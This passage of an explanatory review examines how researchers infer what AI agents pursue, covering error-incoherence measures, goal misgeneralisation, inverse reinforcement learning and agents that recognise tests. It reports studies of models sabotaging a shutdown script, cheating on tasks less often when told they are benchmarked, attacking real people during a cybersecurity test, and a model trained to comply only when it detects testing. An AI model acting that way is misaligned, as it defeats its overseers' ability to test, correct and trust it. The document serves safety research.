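The effect of model size was mixed. As Qwen3 models got larger, their error-incoherence fell on easy MMLU questions, but on the hardest ones it stayed level or rose noisily. It also rose on the hardest questions for Gemma 3 models, but not for Llama 3 models. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. Making these models larger reduced bias much faster than variance, which means they learned to head for the lowest point before they could reach it reliably.

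Averaging several answers to the same question, called ensembling, reduces variance but not bias. With o4-mini on GPQA, the variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers averaged. If an error of 0.4 consists of 0.3 variance and 0.1 bias², averaging three answers cuts the variance to 0.1 and error-incoherence from 75 to 50 per cent. Ensembling is of little help when an agent's actions are irreversible, such as sending a shop's refunds, because the agent can't repeat the action and average the results.

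### From scattered errors to accidents

Hägele and colleagues infer that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. In their example, an AI intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, and the plant melts down.

They expect this because language models become goal-directed optimisers only through training, which may be imperfect, and because small errors accumulate over a long run unless something corrects them. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) gives a similar account of agents, in which chance errors in choosing tools gradually compound.

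The researchers still worry that training can get goals wrong. They think their results make it relatively more important to study reward hacking, which *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes as finding an effective but unintended way to obtain reward. But they say the tasks in their study involved no meaningful mismatch between the training objective and the intended one. The models therefore had little reason to pursue another goal, and the fact that they rarely pursued one consistently is weak evidence about what they would do if they had a reason.

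*Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, another LessWrong post, sharply criticizes the inference. It objects that the study defines "incoherence" technically but draws conclusions from the word's everyday meaning. By this measure, a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would be almost maximally incoherent, though it hardly ever errs. The post also argues that in most of the experiments, error-incoherence stayed level or fell as model size increased.

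In replies below the post, the researchers accepted part of this criticism. One suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name and agreed that some of the writing had overstated the implications for superintelligence. They revised the paper's blog post but maintained that the link with length was very robust and that a model with low bias would be safer, because its misbehaviour would be less consistent across instances.

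A commenter gave a better defence of the inference. A highly capable system with a wrong objective could achieve it and would have little reason to vary the result. If it picked a new objective at random each time, it would undermine its own work on long tasks. Scattered errors would therefore be at least weak evidence against competent pursuit of a wrong goal. The argument is reasonable if the goal determines the outcome that researchers measure, but otherwise the system has no reason to keep that outcome consistent.

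### How a more reliable model can seem less coherent

The measure also has a statistical problem. In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) made up sets of nine answers to a three-option question and scored them with the Hot Mess study's code.

| How the nine answers fall | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|
| Eight right, one wrong | 1.000 |
| Four right, three on one wrong option, two on the other | 0.997 |
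| Three on each option | 0.940 |
| One right, eight on the same wrong option | 0.125 |

A model that is right eight times out of nine is maximally incoherent by this measure, more so than one that spreads its answers evenly. This is because the method assigns each chosen letter a probability of almost 1 and the other letters almost 0, then averages the logarithms of these probabilities. The most common answer ends up with nearly all the probability in the average. If that answer is right, the bias disappears and every error counts as variance.

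This can make error-incoherence rise as a model improves. Suppose a small model always gives the same wrong answer to each of ten questions and is right 70 per cent of the time on ten others. It averages 13 errors per round of questions, three of which depart from its usual answer, so its error-incoherence is about 3/13, or 0.23. A larger model always gets the first ten right and is right 80 per cent of the time on the others. It averages two errors per round, all of which depart from its usual answer, so its error-incoherence is 1, although it changes its answers less often than the small model.

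Graham and colleagues reanalysed the study's data for Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 with four other measures, such as how often two samples disagree. On the hardest fifth of MMLU questions, the largest model in each family scored lower than the smallest on all four measures, but the largest Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models had higher error-incoherence than the smallest ones.

The reanalysis seriously weakens the claim that larger models are less coherent in any ordinary sense. Error-incoherence is still meaningful, though, because it measures whether a model's remaining errors are the kind that a second attempt might avoid, while disagreement between samples measures how often the model changes its answer. The reanalysis also leaves the finding about length mostly intact, because for the main multiple-choice results on length, Hägele and colleagues asked the leading models for a probability for each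 option, not just a letter.

### Newer models and longer tasks

Graham and colleagues also asked 16 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.4, 175 short questions 20 times each. They chose clear questions with high stakes or an obvious good answer, such as whether it is fine to drive after four beers. Another language model sorted the answers into incompatible positions. Depending on the model, all 20 answers were compatible for 71 to 94 per cent of the questions. These results show that recent models seldom contradict themselves on such questions, but they are weak evidence about long tasks because the models were not acting as agents.

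Longer runs provide a better test. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) reports on an agent that attempted 150 tasks eight times each, averaging 61 steps per run. It solved 77 tasks every time and never solved 28 others, and 68 per cent of its runs succeeded. So nearly 60 per cent of the failed runs came from the 28 tasks it never solved.

These figures also limit error-incoherence if each run either passes or fails. The other 45 tasks had an average success rate of about 56 per cent, so their variances add up to at most 45 × 0.56 × 0.44 = 11.1. The total error is 0.32 × 150 = 48. Variance therefore makes up at most about 23 per cent of the error, and most of the failure is consistent. The figures don't compare short runs with long ones, so they don't contradict the trend with length, but they do show that failures on long tasks need not be mostly scattered.

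A pass-or-fail score cannot show whether an agent repeats one mistake or makes a different one in each run. *Confident and Wrong* (Mehta, 2026) therefore compares failed fixes from four models that each tried five times to fix each of 50 software bugs. GPT-5 submitted a fix in every run, but for 19 of the bugs all five fixes failed. Among these failures, fixes to the same bug had an average text similarity of 0.27, compared with 0.01 for fixes to unrelated bugs. Mehta concludes that the agent was repeating the same misreading. That is plausible, but the comparison favors this conclusion, since any two attempts at one bug are likely to edit the same part of the code.

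Repeated failure on the same question is even weaker evidence. In *MortarBench* (2026), a test of agents that process mortgage applications, an error on one version of a question made an error on a second version 3 to 10.7 times as likely, depending on the model. The paper attributes the overwhelming majority of errors to false beliefs. But if a model always got half the questions right and guessed on the rest with a 50 per cent chance of being right, the ratio would be 3 even without false beliefs.

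*VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) provides more direct evidence. Models followed coloured paths in an image and reported a sequence of eight colours. When two runs both failed on an image, they gave the same wrong sequence in 42 to 74 per cent of cases, depending on the model. Chance is very unlikely to explain this agreement, given the number of possible sequences.

The balance also depends on the kind of mistake. *CausalDS* (2026), a test of agents that analyse data, ran each task three times. Of the data-analysis failures that occurred at least once, 52 per cent occurred in all three runs, compared with 36 per cent of reasoning failures and 8 per cent of problems with tools. In *AeroCopilotBench* (2026), which simulates aircraft emergencies, many failures looked accidental. For 10 of the 12 models, more than half the steps missed in failed runs were steps the same model had completed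 in another run of the same task.

### Order in scattered failures

These comparisons all measure errors against the intended result. Choosing a different right answer changes the bias but not the variance. For example, if the correct refund were 48 dollars, the agent that refunds 32 or 48 would have a bias² of 64, and its variance would still be 64. To find order in scattered results, an analyst has to measure a different quantity, which means trying another candidate goal.

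Suppose the customer demands the full 48 dollars, and the agent can issue vouchers as well as refunds. The correct result is still a refund of 40 dollars and no voucher.

| Run | Refund | Voucher | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 0 | 48 |
| 2 | 44 | 4 | 48 |
| 3 | 36 | 12 | 48 |
| 4 | 32 | 16 | 48 |

This agent's refund is wrong in every run but averages exactly 40 dollars, so the error is all variance and error-incoherence is 1. The total it gives away is 8 dollars too high every time, so error-incoherence measured on the total is 0. The variation in the refund is goal-violating under the shop's goal but goal-preserving if the agent is trying to give the customer 48 dollars. The four runs lie on a sloping line, like pairs of finger forces with the same sum.

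The researchers argued in their replies that a model secretly pursuing a wrong goal would show up as bias, because it would consistently achieve a specific outcome. That is true only if they measure that outcome. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that needing well-defined targets limits what they can measure about hidden objectives.

Variation can even be part of a strategy. Another commenter pointed out that the best way to play many games is to randomise. For example, someone who chooses rock, paper or scissors at random, with equal probability, makes unpredictable moves in pursuit of a single goal.

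Results may also scatter because the agent pursues a different goal in each run. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a research task that called for a measure of prediction error. Claude Sonnet 5 instead measured, competently, how much the adoption of digital technology differed between small and medium-sized firms. If other runs had picked other wrong measures, the results would have looked scattered and no single goal would have fit them all, even though the agent pursued one goal consistently within each run.

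An ambiguous instruction can have a similar effect. Graham and colleagues describe an experiment in which models often sabotaged a script meant to shut them down before they finished a task. Other researchers found that the sabotage largely disappeared once the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority over the task. Apparently, the runs had resolved the conflict between the two instructions in different ways.

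Other scattered failures may have no goal in common. *The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, another LessWrong post, suggests many of them happen because a model loses track of information it saw much earlier. As a test, the post proposes repeating that information just before the decision. If the error disappears, the model had probably lost track of its instructions. The post predicts this would fix a large share of the failures, but its author had not run the test.

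Nobody appears to have rescored the Hot Mess failures against other goals, so it is unknown how many of them share one. Each case needs its own check, because a quantity can stay nearly constant over a few runs by chance, as with the weighted finger forces. *ProbeAgent* (2026) describes a suitable kind of check for explanations of a failure. It builds sibling tasks, in which the same error could occur but the incidental details differ, and runs the same agent on them. It attributes the error to the agent's general behaviour only if the error recurs in a large enough share of the siblings, counting repeated errors within one sibling once.

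In the voucher case, a sibling task could have a customer who demands 60 dollars for the same 48-dollar order. If the refund and voucher add up to 60 dollars in every run, the agent is probably giving customers whatever they ask for. A total that stays at 48 dollars would suggest the agent is returning the full price of the order, including delivery. If the totals scatter, the constant sum in the first four runs may have been a coincidence.

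## Inferring what an AI agent is pursuing

In the voucher case, the refund and the voucher both varied, but they always added up to 48 dollars. A quantity that stays constant when it could have varied is one clue to what an agent is pursuing. The analyst has to check that it could have varied. If the shop's software accepts only dollars, the fact that an agent always refunds in dollars is not evidence of its aims. In the voucher case, the total could have varied, because pairing each refund with a voucher from another run gives totals from 32 to 64 dollars.

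The other clue is a preference among methods that achieve the goal equally well. Suppose an agent refunds the correct 40 dollars in each of 20 runs, and in 18 of them it opens the customer record before the order. Either sequence leads to the right refund, so the goal of refunding 40 dollars does not explain the preference.

### Preferences inside the goal-equivalent set

The agent may start with the customer because it has a second aim, such as finding out who is asking before it opens anyone's order. Starting there may also take less work, for example because the customer record lists recent orders and saves a search. Or it may be a habit the agent picked up in training or from the order of the tools in its instructions. People seem to have such preferences too, like the treadmill walkers who mildly preferred one stride.

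More runs under the same conditions would measure the preference more precisely but wouldn't explain it. To explain it, a tester has to change something that matters under only one of the possible explanations.

| Change | If it is a second aim | If it costs less | If it is a habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer has already proved who they are | Preference weakens | No change | No change |
| Opening the customer record first takes two extra calls | Agent accepts some extra calls | Agent switches | No change |
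| The instructions list the order tool first | No change | No change | Agent may switch |

A habit from training could persist through all three changes. The tester would then infer it by elimination, which is weaker evidence because an aim that nobody thought of would also persist. The tester can also measure how strongly the agent pursues a second aim by gradually raising the number of extra calls that aim requires. An agent that makes one extra call to learn who is asking, but not three, has a weak preference for knowing.

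### A useless key in a grid world

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested for such a preference directly. They instructed an agent, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, to reach a goal square on a grid in as few steps as possible. The agent saw the whole grid as text, with one symbol per square, and chose one move at a time.

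The grids ranged from 7×7 to 15×15 squares and from open floors to mazes. For each combination of size and wall density, the researchers generated ten grids and ran the agent ten times on each. They stopped a run once it reached 1.5 times the length of the shortest path. Because a computer can find every shortest path, they could also check whether each move was optimal. The share of optimal moves fell from 97 per cent on the smallest grids to 79 per cent on the largest, and from 100 per cent on open floors to 67 per cent in mazes.

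The researchers then altered the grids without changing their difficulty, by mirroring them, rotating them by 90 degrees, swapping rows with columns, and exchanging the start with the goal. Across 300 pairs of original and altered grids, none of these transformations made a statistically significant difference to the agent's performance. Arghal and colleagues conclude that the agent responded to the task rather than to incidental features of the layout.

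That is reasonable for average performance, but the test could miss a habit. An agent that tends to go right will do better on a grid where the goal is on the right and worse on its mirror image. If the original grids have goals on both sides equally often, the gains and losses cancel out in the average. Checking whether the agent's path in the mirrored grid mirrors its original path would be more likely to reveal the habit.

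In one set of grids, a locked door blocked the way to the goal and a key opened it. The agent fetched the key and reached the goal every time. The researchers then removed the door and left the key, which now did nothing. The agent still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves went towards it. Those moves made up only about 3 per cent of the total, and some would have gone towards the key by chance.

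The last version tests most clearly whether the agent has a preference among goal-equivalent paths. Two equally short paths led to the goal, and one had a useless key on it. The agent collected the key in 67.3 per cent of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4 per cent, compared with 75.5 per cent in a grid with the same layout but no key. Arghal and colleagues conclude that the key biased the agent's choice of path and lowered its success rate.

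#### What the control leaves open

Success fell by about four runs in a hundred, which could easily be chance. The share of optimal moves rose slightly with the key, from 74.3 to 76.0 per cent.

The bias is also less certain than it looks, because the study reports how often the agent succeeded on the matched grid without a key, but not how often it took each path there. The 67.3 per cent therefore has no measured baseline. A baseline of 50 per cent would mean that the key attracted the agent, but that figure is only a guess, because an agent can easily favour one side of a grid. If it took the same path in two-thirds of the runs without a key, the key had no effect.

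Arghal and colleagues also compared the squares visited with and without the key. On average, the squares common to both runs made up 66 per cent of all the squares that either run visited. They interpreted this as a substantial change caused by the key, but the overlap could be this low even if the key had no effect, because two runs on the same grid can differ. Suppose the agent takes one path in two-thirds of runs and another in the rest, whether or not there is a key. Two runs then take the same path with probability (2/3)² + (1/3)² = 5/9. If runs on different paths have a fifth of their squares in common, the average overlap is 5/9 + 4/9 × 1/5, or 64 per cent.

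Putting the key on each path in turn would show whether the agent is pursuing the key or the left path. If it takes the left path in 67 per cent of runs when the key is on the left and in 33 per cent when the key is on the right, it is pursuing the key. If it takes the left path in 67 per cent of runs in both cases, it is pursuing the left path.

If the key does attract the agent, the reason is still unclear. The paths are equally long, so the agent can't be choosing the one with the key to save steps. Arghal and colleagues suspect an association from training, because collecting a key usually brings progress in games. A simpler explanation is the prompt, which describes the key as something that can unlock doors and includes several sentences on how to use it, even when the grid has no door. The agent may then pick up the key as a precaution, since doing so adds no steps. A tester could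 describe the same symbol as a stain on the floor. If the agent still preferred that path, neither the idea of a key nor the instructions about it could be the reason.

### What the model's internals added

An agent that walks away from the goal may be pursuing something else, or may be mistaken about where the goal is. To tell these apart, Arghal and colleagues examined the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. They trained probes, small classifiers that predict what is on a square from its coordinates and the activations.

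The better kind of probe labelled about 70 per cent of squares correctly. It tended to mark several squares around the goal as the goal, but its top prediction was on average less than two steps from the true position, even on the largest grids. So the model's activations contain a rough map of the grid. After the model had reasoned about its next move, accuracy in reading this map fell from 75 to 60 per cent, while the next move became easier to predict.

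On average, 58 per cent of the agent's moves that were wrong on the true grid were optimal on the decoded grid, the agent's own map. The researchers attribute a substantial fraction of the failures to inaccurate beliefs rather than to the agent not pursuing the goal.

This is a useful way to separate beliefs from goals, but 58 per cent probably overstates the result. On an open floor, two of the four moves often lie on a shortest path, so many mistakes would look correct even on a map with the goal in a random place. The share was highest, at 88 per cent, on grids with few walls, where such chance matches are most likely. The agent's moves also fitted the true grid better than the decoded map, so whatever guided them was more accurate than the map.

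A probe can also find information that the model does not use at that point. Arghal and colleagues tested this by patching, which means replacing some of the model's activations with those from a grid where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. Patching a single layer never changed the model's next move in 456 attempts, while patching all the layers at once always changed it. The information affects the choice of move but is spread across the model. The researchers could not show that the map they had decoded steered the agent.

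The researchers trained the probes to detect only agent, goal, wall, open floor and padding, using grids without keys. The probes therefore do not show whether the model treats a useless key as something worth reaching.

### Two goals that agree in every test

Moving the key helps because the two explanations then predict different paths. When two candidate goals have the same goal-equivalent set in the tested setting, every run there that satisfies one also satisfies the other, so no number of runs can show which goal the agent is pursuing. For example, as long as customers ask for the right amount, runs can't distinguish the refund agent that follows the shop's policy from the one that pays whatever the customer asks.

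*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations that this happens to trained agents. The agents were small programs that learned video games by trial and error, not language models. In one game, CoinRun, the agent starts on the left, avoids obstacles and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level.

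Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. For example, one agent was trained on game levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. The same runs achieved both "reach the coin" and "go right", so the two goals had the same goal-equivalent set during training. An observer could not have worked out which goal the agent had learned from any number of training runs, but could have done so by testing it on a single level with the coin in the middle.

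Each new setting distinguishes between only some of the possible goals. The agent might have been heading for the wall rather than going right, so the researchers made the wall passable. All 114 times the agent reached the wall, it went through, which suggests that it was going right. In a maze game, they trained another agent to reach a yellow line and then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem in 89 per cent of cases, so its choice depended more on colour than on shape.

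One of their games also involved keys. The agent earned a reward for opening chests, each of which used up a key, and there were twice as many chests as keys during training. When keys were plentiful, the agent collected all of them before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless. This resembles the behaviour of GPT-OSS-20B. Langosco and colleagues could trace their agent's preference to the scarcity of keys during training because they had chosen the training levels, but nobody can trace a language model's preference for keys that easily.

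The direct way to tell candidate goals apart is to test the agent in new environments. Disturbances during a run also help when they would lead agents with different candidate goals to act differently. For example, a customer raising their demand from 40 to 48 dollars halfway through a run would distinguish the two refund agents, but a brief database failure would not.

Evidence from inside an agent can be misleading about what the agent is pursuing. The CoinRun agent had one part that chose moves and another, the critic, that estimated future reward. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, but the agent ran straight through it. An observer who looked only at the critic would have concluded that the agent was trying to reach the wall.

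Developers can also try to prevent the problem in training. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to pursue it. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes choosing training levels by regret, the gap between the best possible reward and the reward the agent obtains. An agent that always moves right has high regret on levels where the coin is elsewhere, so training concentrates on those levels even if they are rare. In grid-world experiments, this method was more robust than training on randomly varied levels, though it did not always find the policy the theory calls for.

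### Not aiming or not able

An agent may fail a run because it is pursuing a different goal or because it is pursuing the intended one badly. Langosco and colleagues compared these explanations in a tiny grid world by calculating how likely an agent's path would be if it were heading for some square, and how likely it would be under a procedure with no goal. They put the probability that the path was goal-directed at 99.99 per cent for an agent that went to where the goal used to be, and at 7 per cent for an agent that got stuck. The calculation requires a list of every possible goal, which is feasible for the squares of a small grid but not for an agent in an office.

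Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measure what an agent achieves against what it could achieve with the abilities it has:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result with its abilities − random result)

A value of 1 means the agent makes full use of its abilities, and 0 means it does no better than it would by acting at random.

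In one task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 centimetres high, and each measurement contains random error, so measuring a block several times gives a better estimate. A random pair of blocks is 15 centimetres high on average. Suppose a model could reach 18 centimetres if it measured as carefully as it can, but its towers average 17.4. Its goal-directedness is (17.4 − 15) / (18 − 15) = 0.8. A model that measures less accurately and can reach only 17 centimetres, but always does, scores 1 even though its tower is lower.

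The best result that the model's abilities allow is hard to determine. Everitt and colleagues estimate it by testing each ability separately. They ask the model only to estimate the height of a block, and record its errors. They then simulate a builder who makes errors of that size and always picks the two blocks that seem tallest.

They tested eight models, the newest from early 2025. Most scored below 1 on at least some tasks. All eight took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, noted that it should probably measure again, but didn't. Adding "really go for it" to the instructions improved the results, though not to the level the models were capable of. Telling the model that its answer didn't matter made the results worse.

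Newer models have replaced all of these, so the method is now more useful than the scores. To apply it to the refund agent, a tester can give the agent the order and the shop's policy and ask only for the correct amount. If the agent answers 40 dollars every time but refunds 48 in full runs, the error isn't due to an inability to calculate the refund. Error-incoherence can't distinguish inability from other causes, because an agent that always refunds 48 dollars scores 0 whatever the reason.

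A low score still does not show what the agent is pursuing instead. Everitt and colleagues measure only how far a model pursues the goal in its prompt. They point out that training may also have rewarded short answers and quick completion, so a model that stops measuring early may be doing what it was trained to do. The researchers also assume that the model understands how the parts of the task fit together. They checked this in the logs and found that the models nearly always did, though they needed prompting to look beyond their first arrangement of the blocks.

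Introducing a disturbance does little to distinguish an agent that doesn't care about the disturbance from one that can't correct it, since either may leave it uncorrected. Testing the agent on simpler versions of the task does help, and so does examining its internal states, if they show that it has misjudged the situation.

### Many rewards for one behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to calculate an agent's goal from its behaviour. The goal is represented as a reward function, which assigns a number to every action in every situation, and the method assumes that the agent acts to collect as much reward as possible. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that infinitely many reward functions may fit the same behaviour. The simplest is a constant reward, which fits any behaviour because the agent earns the same whatever it does.

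Some of this ambiguity is harmless. For example, giving the refund agent 2 points for a correct refund instead of 1 does not change what it should do. The paper calls this kind of ambiguity, which includes the constant reward, representational. It calls ambiguity experimental when two rewards both explain the behaviour in the tested environment but would lead to different behaviour in another, as with rewarding the correct refund and rewarding whatever the customer asks for. An observer who can choose the environments and sees the agent act optimally in each can remove the experimental ambiguity, sometimes with only a few environments.

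Variation between runs can help here too. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study agents that earn a bonus for keeping their actions random. Such an agent takes its best action more often, but not always, and the frequencies show how much it prefers one action to another:

P(action) ∝ e^(Q/τ)

Q is the total reward the agent expects from the action, including later rewards, and τ is the size of the bonus. If the refund agent were of this kind and opened the customer record first in 18 of 20 runs, that choice would be worth τ × ln 9, or about 2.2τ, more to it than opening the order first. If an agent always took its best action, its choices would show which action it preferred but not by how much.

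But Q combines the reward for an action with the rewards that follow it. The agent might value opening the customer record for its own sake, or only because it leads to safer payments. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch prove that an observer can recover the reward, up to a constant, by watching the agent in sufficiently different environments or under two different discount factors, which set how much later rewards count.

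The result does not apply directly to language models, because the tester controls part of their randomness. For a choice that depends on a single token, halving the temperature turns odds of 9 to 1 into 81 to 1 without changing the agent's goal. Testers can therefore compare frequencies only between runs at the same temperature.

#### When the goal is known but the agent's beliefs are not

An observer may be unable to predict an agent's behaviour even after identifying its goal. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) examines which choices an observer can rule out in a new environment, assuming that the agent chooses whatever it expects to work best and that its expectations are correct in the environment where the observer has watched it.

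In one example, an AI system chooses between two treatments. Forty per cent of patients have a certain blood pressure. Among them, treatment 1 leaves everyone healthy and treatment 0 leaves half healthy. A hospital now wants to use the system for patients who take another drug, which gives them all that blood pressure.

The other 60 per cent of patients have never had that blood pressure, so the system's past behaviour doesn't show what it expects for them. If it expects treatment 1 to cure all of them and treatment 0 none, treatment 1 will seem better by (0.4 + 0.6) − 0.2 = 0.8. If it expects the opposite, treatment 1 will seem worse, since 0.4 − (0.2 + 0.6) = −0.4. The difference can be anywhere between −0.4 and 0.8, so the observer can't rule out either treatment.

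The range is wider if the system's goal is only similar to the intended one. If at least 90 per cent of the patients who are healthy by the hospital's measure are also healthy by the system's own measure, the range is −0.64 to 0.82. If the observer knows nothing about how the two measures are related, the range is −1 to 1 and the past behaviour is useless for this purpose. The same happens if the observer tells the system that something has changed but not what.

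Watching the system in more environments narrows the range. The most informative experiment would give the second drug to simulated patients, which is a disturbance in the sense of Powers's test, and record which treatment the system chooses. Knowing how the system represents the effects of each treatment would also narrow the range, and Bellot and colleagues take their results as a reason to study such internal models. Their bounds assume that an agent acts consistently on its expectations, so an agent that sometimes acts at random would be even harder to predict.

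### Agents that recognise a test

All of these remedies assume that an agent behaves in a test as it would in real use. An agent that refunds 40 dollars whenever it notices a test, and 48 otherwise, would pass every test it recognised, and its runs in those tests would show no goal-violating variation.

Santos-Grueiro (2026) formalises this in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*. An agent's actions may depend on the conversation so far and on any signal that it is being tested. Two hypotheses about its goals are indistinguishable if they give the same probability to everything the tester could observe. For any finite set of tests, an agent that always complies and one that complies only when it detects a test can be indistinguishable. Good behaviour therefore shows that the agent is one of those that behave well in the tests, but not which one.

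The conclusion follows almost directly from the assumptions, so its practical relevance depends on how well they describe real agents. Santos-Grueiro shows that such an agent can exist by training a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply when its prompt openly signals a test and to behave differently otherwise. The argument holds even if the agent deceives no one, because a model that has merely learned to associate good behaviour with the style of test questions would produce the same results. Tests remain useful because the failures they find are still real.

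#### How often models notice

Current models are good at recognising tests when asked. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models a set of 746 records of conversations and agent runs, some from tests and some from real use. They scored each model by how often it rated a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, where guessing gives 0.5. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three main companies did best in its family. Li and colleagues did not measure whether the models think about tests unprompted or act differently because of them.

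A trace often does not show that the agent has noticed it is being tested. According to IAPS's briefing *Evaluation Awareness*, UK government testers found that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80 per cent of the time but mentioned this in only 2.3 per cent of interactions. Its predecessor identified tests 72 per cent of the time and mentioned this in 11 per cent of interactions. An analyst who searched the traces for remarks about testing would have wrongly concluded that the newer model was less aware of being tested.

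Anthropic has also looked inside its models for awareness of being tested. In the forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema quotes the company's finding that internal readings linked this awareness to a concrete choice by the model in 43 per cent of transcripts from a behavioural audit of Claude Mythos 5.2. The figures for three earlier models were between 32 and 36 per cent. Cheema objects that Anthropic does not report how the awareness changed the choices, or by how much. The objection is fair, because a change in the tone of a reply matters much less than a change to a payment.

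#### Whether it changes behaviour

The evidence on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2026 finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested. It also cites a finding by Nayan and colleagues that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities.

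In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice describes a task that tempts agents to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when an added line said that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line lowered the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57 to 53 per cent. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the comparison covers only one task. The line may also have reduced cheating by hinting that somebody disapproves of it. Still, the design is good for repeated runs because only the added line changes.

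Believing that it is being tested can also make a model behave worse. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined an incident in which a model tried to attack real people during a cybersecurity test. When they recreated the situation in simulation, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. They therefore advise testers to count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model reasons as if the situation were a simulation.

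#### What a tester can do about it

A disturbance within a test does not solve this problem, because an agent that has recognised the test can treat the disturbance as part of it. New environments help only if the agent can't distinguish them from real use. For the refund agent, a tester could replay real customer cases with the original wording and records, and compare the results with those from invented cases. This comparison is easy to run, but it would miss an agent that recognised both kinds of case as tests.

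Evidence from inside the model is the most promising remedy for the problem that models may behave differently when tested. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, found that simple probes could separate test prompts from real ones using the activations of Llama-3.3-70B, so a tester need not rely on what the model writes. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports that Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its activations until it behaved during a test as it did with real users.

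Adjusting a model in this way requires access to its internals, which outside testers often lack. Hua and colleagues had also planted the behaviour themselves, so they knew what the model did with real users and could tell when the adjustment had worked. A tester does not know in advance what an ordinary agent does with real users. If the refund changed from 40 to 48 dollars after an adjustment, the agent might have stopped treating the run as a test, or the adjustment might have damaged its ability to calculate the refund.

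## How many runs are needed and what can go wrong in the statistics

The five runs with two fingers had a variance ratio of 97, but another five runs by the same person could give a very different ratio.

### Sampling error in the variance ratio

If the deviations along and across the goal-equivalent line are independent and follow bell curves, the spread of measured ratios around the true ratio depends only on the number of runs. Someone whose fingers do not compensate for each other at all has a true ratio of 1. This person's measured ratio would fall between about 0.1 and 9.6 in 95 per cent of experiments with five runs, and between 0.4 and 2.5 in 95 per cent of experiments with 20 runs. By the same calculation, a measured ratio of 97 from five runs is compatible with any true ratio from about 10 to 930.

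The ratio is also skewed, because it can't fall below zero but has no upper limit. With five runs and a true ratio of 1, half of all experiments give a ratio below 1, but the average ratio is 2. Very high ratios occur when the goal-violating variance happens to be almost zero. In the five finger runs, all of that variance comes from runs 4 and 5, which each missed the target by half a newton. If they had each missed by a quarter of a newton (with right-finger forces of 7.25 and 2.75), the ratio would have been 353, and if both had hit the target exactly, it would have been infinite.

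Averaging such ratios across people is misleading. Ratios of 4 and ¼ represent equally strong patterns in opposite directions, but their average is 2.1. Their natural logarithms are 1.39 and −1.39, which average to 0. Verrel (2010), in *Distributional properties and variance-stabilizing transformations for measures of uncontrolled manifold effects*, therefore recommends taking logarithms of both variances before any statistical test. This does not work when the goal-violating variance is exactly zero, because zero has no logarithm.

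### Many joints and few attempts

An arm with ten joint angles has ten variances and 45 covariances, which describe how each pair of joints varies together. Twenty attempts are not many for estimating 55 numbers. The directions in which the joints vary most and least are much harder to estimate than the variance ratio, which needs only two sums of squares. Fifteen attempts can differ from their average in at most 14 independent directions. A recording of 20 finger joints would therefore show no variation in at least six directions, whatever the person was doing, and a search for the steadiest combination of joints would always find a perfectly steady one.

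Reimann's *Principles of selective stabilization in high-dimensional state spaces* offers a test for a goal chosen in advance. A computer changes the recorded pattern of joint variation as little as possible to make the ratio exactly 1. It then draws 500 artificial data sets from the changed pattern and counts how many have a ratio at least as high as the real one. A second version compares two candidate goals using artificial data in which both have the same ratio.

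Reimann checked the tests on 10,000 simulated experiments, each with 20 attempts by an arm with ten joint angles. The false alarm rate should be 5 per cent, and it was 5.7 per cent for a single goal and 4.7 per cent for the comparison. This is reassuring, but the simulated joints all varied equally and independently, unlike real joints.

Reimann then reanalysed an experiment in which 11 people reached for a target that sometimes jumped. Across the group, both kinds of variance were significantly higher when the target might jump, at each of the two moments Reimann examined. When each person's data were tested separately, each of these four increases was significant in only four to six people. The others may have had increases too small to detect in so few attempts, but the group result alone would have suggested a more uniform effect.

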